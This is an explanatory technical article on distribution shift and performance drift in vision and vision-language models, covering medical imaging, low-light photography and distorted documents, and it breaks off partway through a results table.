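# Distribution shift and performance drift in vision models on low-light, distorted and medical images

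## What distribution shift and performance drift are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or validate a model and the data it now receives. Performance drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model does its task. Vision models take images and return a label, an outline or a written answer. Both problems affect them because cameras, scanners, and the people and scenes they capture change after testing ends.

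Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its radiologists test the classifier on a few thousand of the hospital's own images, all from one X-ray machine, and are satisfied. Two years later the hospital replaces the machine. The new one sharpens edges and distributes grey levels differently. The radiologists get used to it within a week, but nobody changes the classifier. The validation study covered only images from the old machine, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on images from the new one.

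No one can know whether accuracy has fallen without measuring it. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers of three standard designs on images from one of the two makes of X-ray machine in PadChest, a large public collection, and tested them on images from the other. They matched the test groups for age and for the share of patients with pneumonia. Classifiers trained on images from Imaging Dynamics machines became substantially worse at ranking patients with pneumonia above those without it when tested on images from Philips machines. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on Imaging Dynamics images than on Philips ones.

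### From pixels to an answer

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for colour. A classifier passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic that turn it into a representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. A final layer uses a weighted sum of those numbers to give each finding a raw score, called a logit. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a logit $z$ into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of −2 becomes about 0.12. The software flags the finding if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, usually on validation images from the original site. The threshold stays fixed when the scores shift, which can cause missed findings or false alarms.

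A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in text. An image encoder first converts the image into numbers, much as in a classifier. A language model then takes these numbers and the words of the question and writes the answer piece by piece, using logits over possible next words. This design does not guarantee that the answer depends on the image.

### Which part of the data changes

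Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the true answer. The joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ describes how often each image turns up together with each answer, and it splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The types of shift differ by which factor changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sets out the classification for medicine and adds a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. Outside medicine, $Z$ is the physical scene.

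| Shift | What changes | Medical example | Non-medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P(X \mid Z)$: how the same anatomy or scene turns into pixels | A model developed on 3-tesla research MRI scans goes to a clinic with weaker 1.5-tesla scanners | A carmaker puts a new camera sensor in front of an existing pedestrian detector |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$: how common each answer is | Pneumonia accounts for more of the chest X-rays in a bad winter | A wildlife camera records more deer during migration |
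| Annotation | $P(Y \mid X)$: how people label the same image | Two hospitals grade the same retinal photograph on different scales | A traffic authority starts counting electric-scooter riders as cyclists instead of pedestrians |

Prevalence shift changes how common a disease is but not how sick and healthy patients look, so $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. The correct probability of disease for a given image still changes. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 10% of all patients have pneumonia, 47% of flagged patients have it. If 20% of all patients have it, that figure rises to 67%. A model that learned its probabilities at the lower rate will therefore understate the risk at the higher one, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes for sepsis.

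Many papers, including *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), classify scanner changes as "covariate shift", meaning that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. This assumption holds only if the same pixel values indicate the same thing on both scanners. If healthy lung on the new scanner appears in the same grey that indicated fluid on the old one, $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too.

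The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that adjusting a model's probabilities for a supposed change in prevalence can make them much worse if the real cause is a change of scanner. Harmonising the images does not correct for a change in prevalence.

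In practice, several types of shift tend to occur together. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The NIH labels were text-mined from radiology reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the test images, so the machines, patients and labelling all changed at once. The models ranked patients better on the Hanoi images than on the NIH images, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

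In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of two of the types, annotation shift and acquisition shift. Their model outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI scans from 53 patients at four centres, labelled by seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator and tested on another, they attributed 7.4% of change in the overlap score to annotation and 1.6% to acquisition. When they trained on one centre and tested on another, they attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to annotation. The spread around each average was larger than the average, so the figures give little more than a rough ordering.

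### A new site and a slow change

When a model moves to a new hospital, the one-off shift is present from the first day, so the hospital can measure it before relying on the model's output. That check cannot detect changes that happen later. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) call the one-off shift "setting drift" and the later changes "temporal drift" in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*.

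Change over time can still be abrupt. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a breast-screening site that phases in a new mammography machine over several weeks, and another where a software update sharpens every image from one week to the next. Diagnostic criteria and reporting standards also change, as *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* observes, so annotation shift can occur over time as well as between places. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) simulates a non-medical example in which a classifier separates vehicles from animals, and "fliers" join the stream of images only at time step 3,501.

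We know less about how often deployed models get worse than one commonly cited statistic suggests. Vela and colleagues tested 128 model-dataset pairs and found degradation in 91% of them. The pairs came from several fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. A drift alarm signals that recent images or outputs differ statistically from an earlier sample, but it does not by itself show that accuracy has dropped.

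### Missing information and mismatch

Some errors occur because the image lacks the information needed to answer correctly. Suppose a system shrinks every X-ray before passing it to the model, and this erases a hairline fracture, so that a broken wrist and an intact one produce identical pixels. Any model must then give both the same answer. If 30% of the wrists that produce those pixels are broken, the most accurate model answers "no fracture" for all of them and is wrong about 30%. More training can't lower that error rate, and neither can a sharpening filter, because it has only the same pixels to work from.

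Other errors come from mismatch, where an image contains the information the model needs but in a form that its training did not cover. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) reports a breast-density classifier whose AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.52 on mammograms from one make of machine. The detail was already in the files, and rescaling the grey levels to the range radiologists use for display raised the AUC to 0.80. A further correction raised it to 0.89.

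Ong and colleagues give an eye-clinic example of each. In the first, they exported one retinal scan in three file formats. A thin membrane in front of the retina was barely visible in one version, and the model failed to trace it properly, but it traced everything correctly in another. The export had lost detail that no model could recover from the poor file, though a clinic could recover it by exporting the scan again. In the second example, a model from nearly a decade ago mislabelled retinal layers on scans from an older device. Retraining the model on that device's scans, with its own provisional answers as labels, fixed the problem.

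One wrong answer is not enough to identify which cause produced it. One check is to give the same file to an expert. If the expert can read the answer from it, the problem is mismatch. Otherwise, the cause remains uncertain, since a model may detect patterns that people miss.

### Measuring performance

For example, a classifier scores ten patients, five of whom have pneumonia. It gives five patients a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, and four of them have it. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and one of them has it. The classification threshold is 0.5.

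- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the classifier flags: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged: also 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Of the 25 possible pairs, the sick patient scores higher in 16, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, so the AUC is 20/25, or 0.80.
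- The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. Eight patients contribute 0.04 each and two contribute 0.64 each, which gives 0.16. Lower is better.
- Calibration error compares stated probabilities with what happened. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups patients by stated probability, takes the gap between the average probability and the actual share of sick patients in each group, and averages the gaps by group size. Here 80% of the "0.8" group and 20% of the "0.2" group are sick, so the error is 0.

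Now the hospital replaces its machine. The patients are the same, but on the new images every probability comes out at half its former value, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.2 becomes 0.1.

| Measure | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.245 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But the classifier no longer flags any patients, and its Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning every patient a probability of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore sensitivity and specificity, but the probabilities would still be wrong.

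Published results can be nearly this stark. In the November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues, a DenseNet-121 classifier detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% (1 of 121 radiographs) at Stanford, where its AUC for oedema was still above 0.82. In the 2023 mammography work, Roschewitz and colleagues found that expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.29 on a new scanner while AUC stayed about the same. Calibration can also worsen over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* cites seven models for predicting kidney injury that became less well calibrated over nine years but kept their ability to rank patients.

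### Corruption benchmarks

Waiting for a real scanner change is slow, so researchers often damage test images on purpose. The standard method goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This dataset applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The photographs and their labels stay the same, so the method in effect produces only an artificial acquisition shift, and any loss of accuracy comes from the change in the pixels.

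For each corruption $c$ they add up a model's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a common network at the time, scored 76.7%. On clean images its error rate was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage when the images were corrupted. A relative version subtracts each model's clean error first, to isolate the decline. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the test corruptions, because the aim is to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen, and because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not carry over to others.

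Severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine VLMs on MMBench, a general image-question set, and found that mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. Simple corruptions also don't predict the effects of real equipment changes well. Stammel and colleagues altered the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of X-rays, and every one of these tests underestimated the performance loss on Philips machines. A generative model that redrew each X-ray as if the other machine had made it gave a much closer estimate.

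### The no-image baseline

VLMs present a further complication because they can often answer from the question alone. The no-image baseline is a model's score with the image removed. Saxena and colleagues subtract this baseline from the score on clean images to get the "visual gain", then express each loss from corruption as a share of that gain.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the image added only 7.1 points to the score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, and the worst corruption removed 7.4 points, wiping out the whole benefit. On MMBench the image added 48.2 points, and the worst corruption removed 26.3, a little over half. Judged by the raw drops alone, the model would look more robust on MMMU-Pro.

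Larger models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models, all since superseded, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. After training on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions. Accuracy without images also depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was there.

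The mix of correct answers in a test set also affects accuracy. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In one block of questions, every finding was present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on that block. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage because any constant answer scores 50%. Over all the questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 49.4%.

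LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the multimodal systems, answered "yes" to every question. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiographs with random noise, all its correct answers stayed the same, which a corruption benchmark would score as perfect robustness. Another system, Gemma-4-26B, did not say whether a finding was present when it had no image, so it has no usable baseline on those questions. The researchers therefore also replaced each radiograph with one from another patient for which the opposite answer was correct. The four systems that did use the image changed only about half of their correct answers.

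## What low light does to an image and to a model's answers

Images taken in low light are dim, unlike the bright images that most models trained on, and they lack fine detail because the sensor collects too little light to record it.

### From photons to a file

During an exposure, each pixel in a camera sensor turns arriving photons into electrons, and a readout circuit converts the charge into a whole number. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels pointed at the same white paper rarely collect the same number. This variation, called shot noise, comes from the light itself, so a better sensor can't remove it. The photon count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, so the count varies by about 1% when the average is 10,000 photons and by about 10% when it is 100.

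The electronics also add errors. Read noise is the random error in measuring the charge, often a few electrons per pixel, and it doesn't shrink as the light dims. Row noise gives every pixel in a row the same offset, which shows up as faint horizontal bands. Quantisation noise comes from rounding each measurement to a whole number.

The camera's software then turns the raw counts into an ordinary image file. One step, gamma encoding, scales brightness to between 0 and 1 and raises it to the power 1/2.2. This gives dark tones a larger share of the 256 values in an 8-bit file. A surface that reflects 10% as much light as white paper gets a value of about 90, instead of about 26 under proportional coding.

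Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop down halves the light. If $v$ is a pixel's value in the file and the exposure falls by $\Delta EV$ stops, the new value is

$$v' = 255\left(2^{-\Delta EV}\left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2} = 2^{-\Delta EV/2.2}\,v$$

A drop of nine stops leaves 1/512 of the light and multiplies every gamma-encoded pixel value by 0.059. White falls from 255 to 15, which leaves about 15 grey levels above black for the whole picture. Without gamma encoding, white would fall to 0.5 and almost everything would round to black.

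### A thin line on a drawing

Suppose someone photographs an engineering drawing. Each pixel of blank paper collects 1,000 photons on average. A thin line covers half of each pixel it crosses, so those pixels collect 500. Assume that each photon frees one electron. The contrast-to-noise ratio compares the difference between the two with the random variation in that difference:

$$\text{CNR} = \frac{N_{\text{paper}} - N_{\text{line}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{paper}} + N_{\text{line}} + 2\sigma^2}}$$

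Here $\sigma$ is the read noise in electrons. It counts twice because the comparison involves two pixels.

| Light | Paper | Line | Read noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 12.9 |
| 1/64 (six stops down) | 15.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/64 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3 | 1.2 |

In full light, a line pixel almost never comes out brighter than the paper beside it, but at a ratio of 1.2 it does about 11% of the time. Read noise of 3 electrons lowers the ratio only from 12.9 to 12.8 in full light, but by a quarter in the dark.

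A long line can still be visible at this noise level, because averaging $n$ pixels along it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging 100 pixels brings the ratio from 1.2 back to 12, but a decimal point or the gap in a dashed line may be only four pixels long, which gives 2.4. A dark photograph can therefore show the outline of a part but lose the dimension printed next to it. Averaging helps less with horizontal lines, because the pixels along them share the same row noise, which averaging doesn't reduce.

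The same example shows why darkening a photograph on a computer is too easy a test of low-light performance. Dividing every linear brightness value by 64 shrinks the noise along with the contrast, so the ratio stays near 13, or slightly lower because of rounding. A camera in a room with 1/64 of the light would record a ratio of 1.2. This may partly explain why the strongest darkening that Saxena and colleagues tested reduced VLMs' accuracy so little.

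### DarkQA

In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on both kinds of darkening. They took 3,911 frames from 3D scans of 52 homes and wrote rules that turn the scans' labels into about 9,400 question-image pairs. The questions cover what a household robot might need to know: the type of room, whether it suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether an object is present, what colour it is, and which object is closest. Each question has a short list of possible answers, and random guessing would get 33.35% right.

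Every image has a well-lit version, L0, and five darker levels. The last column below applies the formula above to a white pixel.

| Level | Stops down | Light left | White pixel (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

Each level comes in two versions, one that is only dimmed and one that also has noise added. To make the noisy version, the researchers converted the picture back to an estimate of the raw sensor data, added shot, read, row and quantisation noise, and then dimmed and re-encoded it. To get the shot noise of a dark scene, they divided the signal by a factor between 100 and 300, drew random photon counts, and multiplied by the same factor. They set the final brightness separately, so a moderately dim image can have the grain of a very dark scene, much as a real photograph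 does when the camera amplifies a weak signal.

Park and colleagues tested this simulation against pairs of real indoor photographs, one bright and one dark, from an Intel RealSense camera. They darkened each bright photograph by the same amount with and without the noise model. Pixel by pixel, adding the noise model brought the result only slightly closer to the real dark photograph. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures this closeness in decibels, rose from 25.39 to 26.06. The noise itself became much closer to the real noise, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, falling from 14.8 to 3.3. These results support the noise model for one camera, but they don't show whether vision models lose as much accuracy on real dark photographs as on simulated ones.

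The seven VLMs were GPT-4o and six open-weight models from the LLaVA, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All of them lost accuracy as the images got darker, and they lost more with noise than with dimming alone. GPT-4o scored highest throughout. At L5 some of the others scored below the no-image baseline, in which GPT-4 answered from only the question and the answer choices. Part of that shortfall could be due to GPT-4 being better at guessing, but scores of 30–35% at L4 and L5 are no better than chance.

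The answers of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, suggest how a dark image can be worse than none. At L5 it answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, though black was correct for only 15.0%. It could have scored at most 27.3% on colour, even with all its other answers right. "Black" describes the pixels fairly well, so the model probably mistook the darkness of the room for the colour of the object. A text-only model can't be misled this way because it receives no image. The LLaVA model also answered "living room" to 67.0% of the questions about room type, about twice as often as it should have.

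At L5, the same model missed 89.36% of the objects that were present and wrongly reported 4.96% of those that were absent. Its balanced accuracy was 52.8%, barely above chance. If half of the objects someone asks about are present, an object that the model calls absent has a 48% chance of being present, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before the model answered.

### How people compare

For its human comparison, DarkQA used OpenEQA, an existing set of open-ended questions about recorded walks through homes, instead of its own questions. Park and colleagues darkened the recordings with their noise model and had a language model mark the answers. People scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o in good light (85.1% against 75.0%) and 2 points higher at L2 (74.2% against 72.4%), but 16 points lower at L4 (50.7% against 66.8%).

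GPT-4o got more out of these dark files than people did by looking at them, but that doesn't mean it would see better than a person in a dark room. At L4 the brightest possible pixel has a value of 24, and on most screens the picture is nearly black. A model receives the pixel values themselves and can tell 11 from 14 where a viewer can't. In a real room, a person's eyes would also adapt to the dark. The paper doesn't report the screen settings or whether people could brighten the images, which might have changed the result. It also gives no score for GPT-4o on these questions without the recordings, so some of the 66.8% may come from guesses based on the questions' wording.

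### Other tests at night

Models also lose accuracy on real night footage. For *EgoNight*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) filmed 20 walks around Sofia with a body-worn camera, by day and again at night. On the night walk, the wearer watched the daytime video on a phone to match its pace and viewpoint. They also rendered 50 indoor pairs in which only the lighting differed. Accuracy across ten VLMs fell at night by an average of 25.0% on the real pairs and 32.8% on the rendered ones. The drop was larger for recognising objects and reading text than for navigation or counting, which were already hard by day. The best models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered only about 31% of the night questions correctly.

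Training on night footage helped a little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on real night videos rose from 16.4% to 25.6% after fine-tuning on other videos from the set. Tuning only the image encoder gave 20.9%, and tuning only the language model gave 22.3%. The language model doesn't process the pixels directly, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how these questions are asked and answered.

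Models can err in opposite directions in low light. Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, rendered a person in outdoor scenes at different distances and asked 17 small VLMs whether anyone was visible. Accuracy fell from 92.8% by day to 68.4% at night for InternVL3-8B, from 89.5% to 64.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 78.0% to 54.7% for YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. Gemma-3-4B had the best night accuracy, 86.3%, but its macro-F1, which gives "person" and "no person" equal weight, was only 52.4%. It probably answered "yes" to most of the images marked "no", the opposite of the LLaVA model's tendency in DarkQA. The night labels complicate this, because they count a person as absent when a human viewer couldn't make the figure out, so a model that detected the person would be marked wrong.

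Newer models do well at describing night scenes. *NightIQA* (November 2026) tested 22 models on 1,078 questions about night photographs. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 89.9% of the perception questions correctly, but 73.3% of those about technical faults such as colour noise and uneven exposure. Its descriptions of dark scenes are therefore more reliable than its judgements of photo quality. The benchmark has no daytime versions of the photographs, so it can't show how much darkness lowered accuracy.

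*NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) has the same limitation. On dashcam footage from six cities, people predicted whether a pedestrian would cross the road with 88.2% accuracy, ChatGPT with 79.1% and Gemini with 60%. The researchers kept only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible and located them with YOLOv8, another conventional detector. The test therefore excluded pedestrians too dark for YOLOv8 to find, who are the ones a car is most likely to miss.

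### Detecting pedestrians on real roads

Cars using driver-assistance systems have crashed in poor visibility, so results from real roads matter more here than results from rendered scenes. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors, Pedestron and YOLO26x, trained on daytime images from EuroCity Persons, a large collection of street images from 12 European countries. They then fine-tuned both on real night images. They measured the miss rate, averaged over nine settings that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image.

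| Detector | Training images | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron | Day | 14% | 20% |
| Pedestron | Day, then night | not reported | 14% |
| YOLO26x | Day | 15% | 19% |
| YOLO26x | Day, then night | not reported | 16% |

Retraining recovered most of the loss, which means much of it came from a mismatch between the training and test images. But a gap remained that is not visible in the overall average. For pedestrians who were reasonably large and mostly unobstructed, Pedestron's miss rate was 4% by day and 11% at night, and retraining lowered the night rate only to 7%. The day and night images show different streets and people, so light may not account for all of the difference.

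Because labelled night images are scarce, George and colleagues also tried generating them. They trained an image generator to redraw daytime street scenes as night scenes and reused the original pedestrian labels. Training Pedestron on the generated images alone lowered its night miss rate from 20% to 16%, and adding about 850 real night images lowered it to 14%. InstructPix2Pix, an off-the-shelf image editor, also produced night-like scenes but distorted the pedestrians, and training on its output raised the miss rate to 37%.

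Another option is lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses and so doesn't need daylight. *WorkIng* (2026) reports overall detection scores of 81.6 for a lidar detector and 44.0 for a camera-only one in real highway work zones at night. By day the scores were 79.4 and 43.5, so darkness explains little of lidar's lead. The day and night scores aren't directly comparable, because the night test left out pedestrians, buses and motorcycles, which were too rare in the footage.

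### Brightening the image first

Low-light enhancement software brightens an image, and usually removes noise, before the model receives it. Brightening alone doesn't help with the drawing. Multiplying the dark picture by 64 restores the original contrast of 500, but the noise grows to 412, so the ratio of contrast to noise stays at 1.2. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts the noise to about a third, but it also cuts the contrast of a one-pixel line to a third, so the ratio hardly changes. Averaging along the line would triple the ratio, but this requires the line's position. A trained enhancer estimates that position based on its training images, and it can erase a real stroke or add one that was never there.

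Enhancement can still help a model by correcting the mismatch. Park and colleagues ran their noisy images through an enhancer called DarkIR before giving them to the VLMs. Accuracy rose at L4 and L5 but fell at L1 to L3, and it never returned to the level for well-lit images. At L5 the image has only 15 grey levels, so brightening it can do little further harm. At L1 white still has a value of 136, and the enhancer's changes may reduce accuracy more than the dimness did. The researchers suggest that current enhancers may suit only certain levels of darkness.

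The effect of enhancement also depends on the model. Yee and colleagues processed their midnight scenes as a night-vision camera might, with automatic gain, noise removal and contrast adjustment. This raised InternVL3-8B from 68.4% to 79.0% and GPT-4o-mini from 64.3% to 76.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.7% to 74.7%. YOLO11x gained only two points. *AMIEOD* (2026) suggests that detectors may benefit less than expected because enhanced images still differ from the well-lit images they were trained on. One response is to train the enhancer and the detector together. In *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026), an enhancer designed for dark drone photographs of bridges improved damage detection. It is therefore best to test enhancement with the model that will be used, on images as dark as those expected.

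### A hidden shift in the enhancement benchmarks

Developers usually choose enhancers by their scores on the LOL benchmarks, which pair dark photographs with bright ones of the same scene. The bright photograph serves as the label, and an enhancer scores well if its output is close to that label. *What Does LOL Measure?* (Srinivasan, October 2026) showed that the test labels in two of these benchmarks differ from the training labels.

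LOL-v1 has 485 training pairs and only 15 test pairs. The 15 dark test photographs appear in a later benchmark, LOLv2-Real, with labels of nearly identical brightness but different colour. The LOL-v1 test labels are typically 1.48 times as saturated as the LOLv2-Real labels for the same photographs, while the LOL-v1 training labels match the paler LOLv2-Real colours. This is annotation shift, and an enhancer that learns the training colours perfectly will produce images that are too pale compared with the LOL-v1 test labels.

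LOLv2-Real's test set is the last 100 images in the collection, and their labels are 14% darker than the training labels, with no comparable change in the dark inputs. Srinivasan checked this with seven versions of enhancers that had never trained on bright labels and so couldn't have learned the benchmark's style. All seven scored 2.4 to 5.5 decibels higher on the test set than on the training set. On a synthetic benchmark without the shift, their scores changed by less than half a decibel.

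Some published results depend on adjustments that happen to compensate for these shifts. The released test script for one leading method, HVI-CIDNet, multiplies brightness by 0.80 on LOLv2-Real. Without that step, its PSNR falls from 23.89 to 20.56 decibels, which means the squared error roughly doubles, and another method, IAT, ranks first. The best multiplier on the training images is 1.02, so tuning on them would not have led to darkening the output. Srinivasan does not know how the developers chose the setting and does not conclude that the method is bad. The 15 test images in LOL-v1 are too few to rank the leading methods, because the 95% interval for a single method's score spans up to 5.2 decibels.

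Three of the four enhancers in DarkQA (Retinexformer, Zero-DCE and RUAS) are also in this audit. Even a corrected LOL score would be a poor guide to their value for a VLM, because it measures how close an image is to a reference photograph, not whether a model can answer a question about the scene.

### When the light never arrived

When a sensor has collected too few photons, the remaining options are a longer exposure, more light or a different sensor, such as an event camera. An event camera's pixels report changes in brightness as they happen, and it can cover a brightness range of a million to one, far wider than an ordinary camera. In *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined event recordings with ordinary images and scaled the images' brightness from a twentieth to twenty times normal. Averaged over 17 brightness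 levels, the event data raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores from 44.7% to 53.1% on multiple-choice questions and from 72.7% to 74.7% on counting. But the team left the event recordings unchanged, whereas an event camera in a room that dark would also have been short of light.

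## How distortion causes misreadings of documents and technical drawings

Blur, warping or resizing can move, merge or break up the marks on a photographed page, so a model can misread the page even when the photo is bright and free of noise. A car is still recognizable when slightly blurred, but in a table or technical drawing, a gap two pixels wide can be all that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

### What distortion does to strokes and symbols

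| Distortion | Effect on the pixels | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Spreads each stroke into its surroundings and fills small gaps | A 3 becomes an 8, or a dashed line (a hidden edge) becomes a solid one (a visible edge) |
| Warping | Moves neighbouring marks by different amounts | A dimension ends up beside the wrong arrow, or a table entry in the wrong row |
| Rotation | Turns symbols, and softens edges because the turned pixels no longer line up with the grid | A 6 becomes a 9 |
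| JPEG compression | Rounds off fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves faint ripples around sharp edges | A speck beside a digit looks like a decimal point |
| Shrinking | Averages or discards pixels | A thin line or a decimal point disappears |

The direction of a blur matters as well as its size. Suppose the camera moves sideways during the exposure and spreads each point over 7 pixels. A vertical stroke 2 pixels wide keeps 2/7 of its contrast, or 29%. A long horizontal stroke keeps nearly all of its contrast, except at its ends. The same movement can therefore fade a "1" and leave the minus sign in front of it sharp.

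Shrinking an image can permanently erase a decimal point. Turning a page upside down removes no information, so any resulting errors come from a mismatch with the training images.

### How resizing and patches add damage

A model's software often shrinks an image before the image encoder receives it. An A1 drawing, 841 mm wide, is about 9,900 pixels wide when scanned at 300 dots per inch. At that size, digits 3.5 mm high are 41 pixels tall, and a line 0.35 mm thick covers 4 pixels. Shrinking the sheet to 1,344 pixels across makes a good scan nearly unreadable, because the digits are then under 6 pixels tall and the line is about half a pixel thick.

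Most image encoders then divide the picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels across, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. On the shrunken sheet, one patch may hold two rows of digits. Later layers combine information across patches, so the model may still recognize a character split between them.

To avoid shrinking a large image, some models cut it into sub-images, process each one at higher resolution, and add a small thumbnail of the whole. The A1 scan would need 368 sub-images if each were 448 pixels across. A cut can also separate a dimension from the line it measures, so that only the thumbnail shows both together.

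*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of resolution on eight models from 2024 and 2025. The images for 1,200 questions were resized to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge. Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images at their own resolution, answered 60% of questions correctly at the largest size, 53% at 448 pixels and 36% at 112. LLaVA-OneVision, which cuts images into pieces, scored 54%, 52% and 42% at the same sizes. Li and colleagues conclude that cutting gives more stable but lower scores. But MiniCPM-o-2.6 also cuts images, and its scores varied about as much as those of Kimi-VL, which doesn't. The overall scores also don't separate out errors on text that a cut has split in two.

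### VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench covers a much wider range of distortions, with 49 types of corruption. Forty-two come at three severities and seven, such as a mirror flip, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. In the final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Saxena and colleagues tested 15 VLMs from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed results below come from the March 2026 preprint and cover nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

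The benchmark expresses each loss as a share of the visual gain introduced earlier. Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on the original images, $A_{\varnothing}$ for accuracy with no image, and $A_{c,s}$ for accuracy under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The visual gain and the relative corruption error are

$$VG = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\varnothing}, \qquad RCE_{c,s} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{VG} \times 100\%$$

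Above 100%, a corrupted image is worse than none. On MMBench, the visual gain averaged 46.7 points, and the losses varied widely.

| Change to the image | Average loss on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement | 30.7 |
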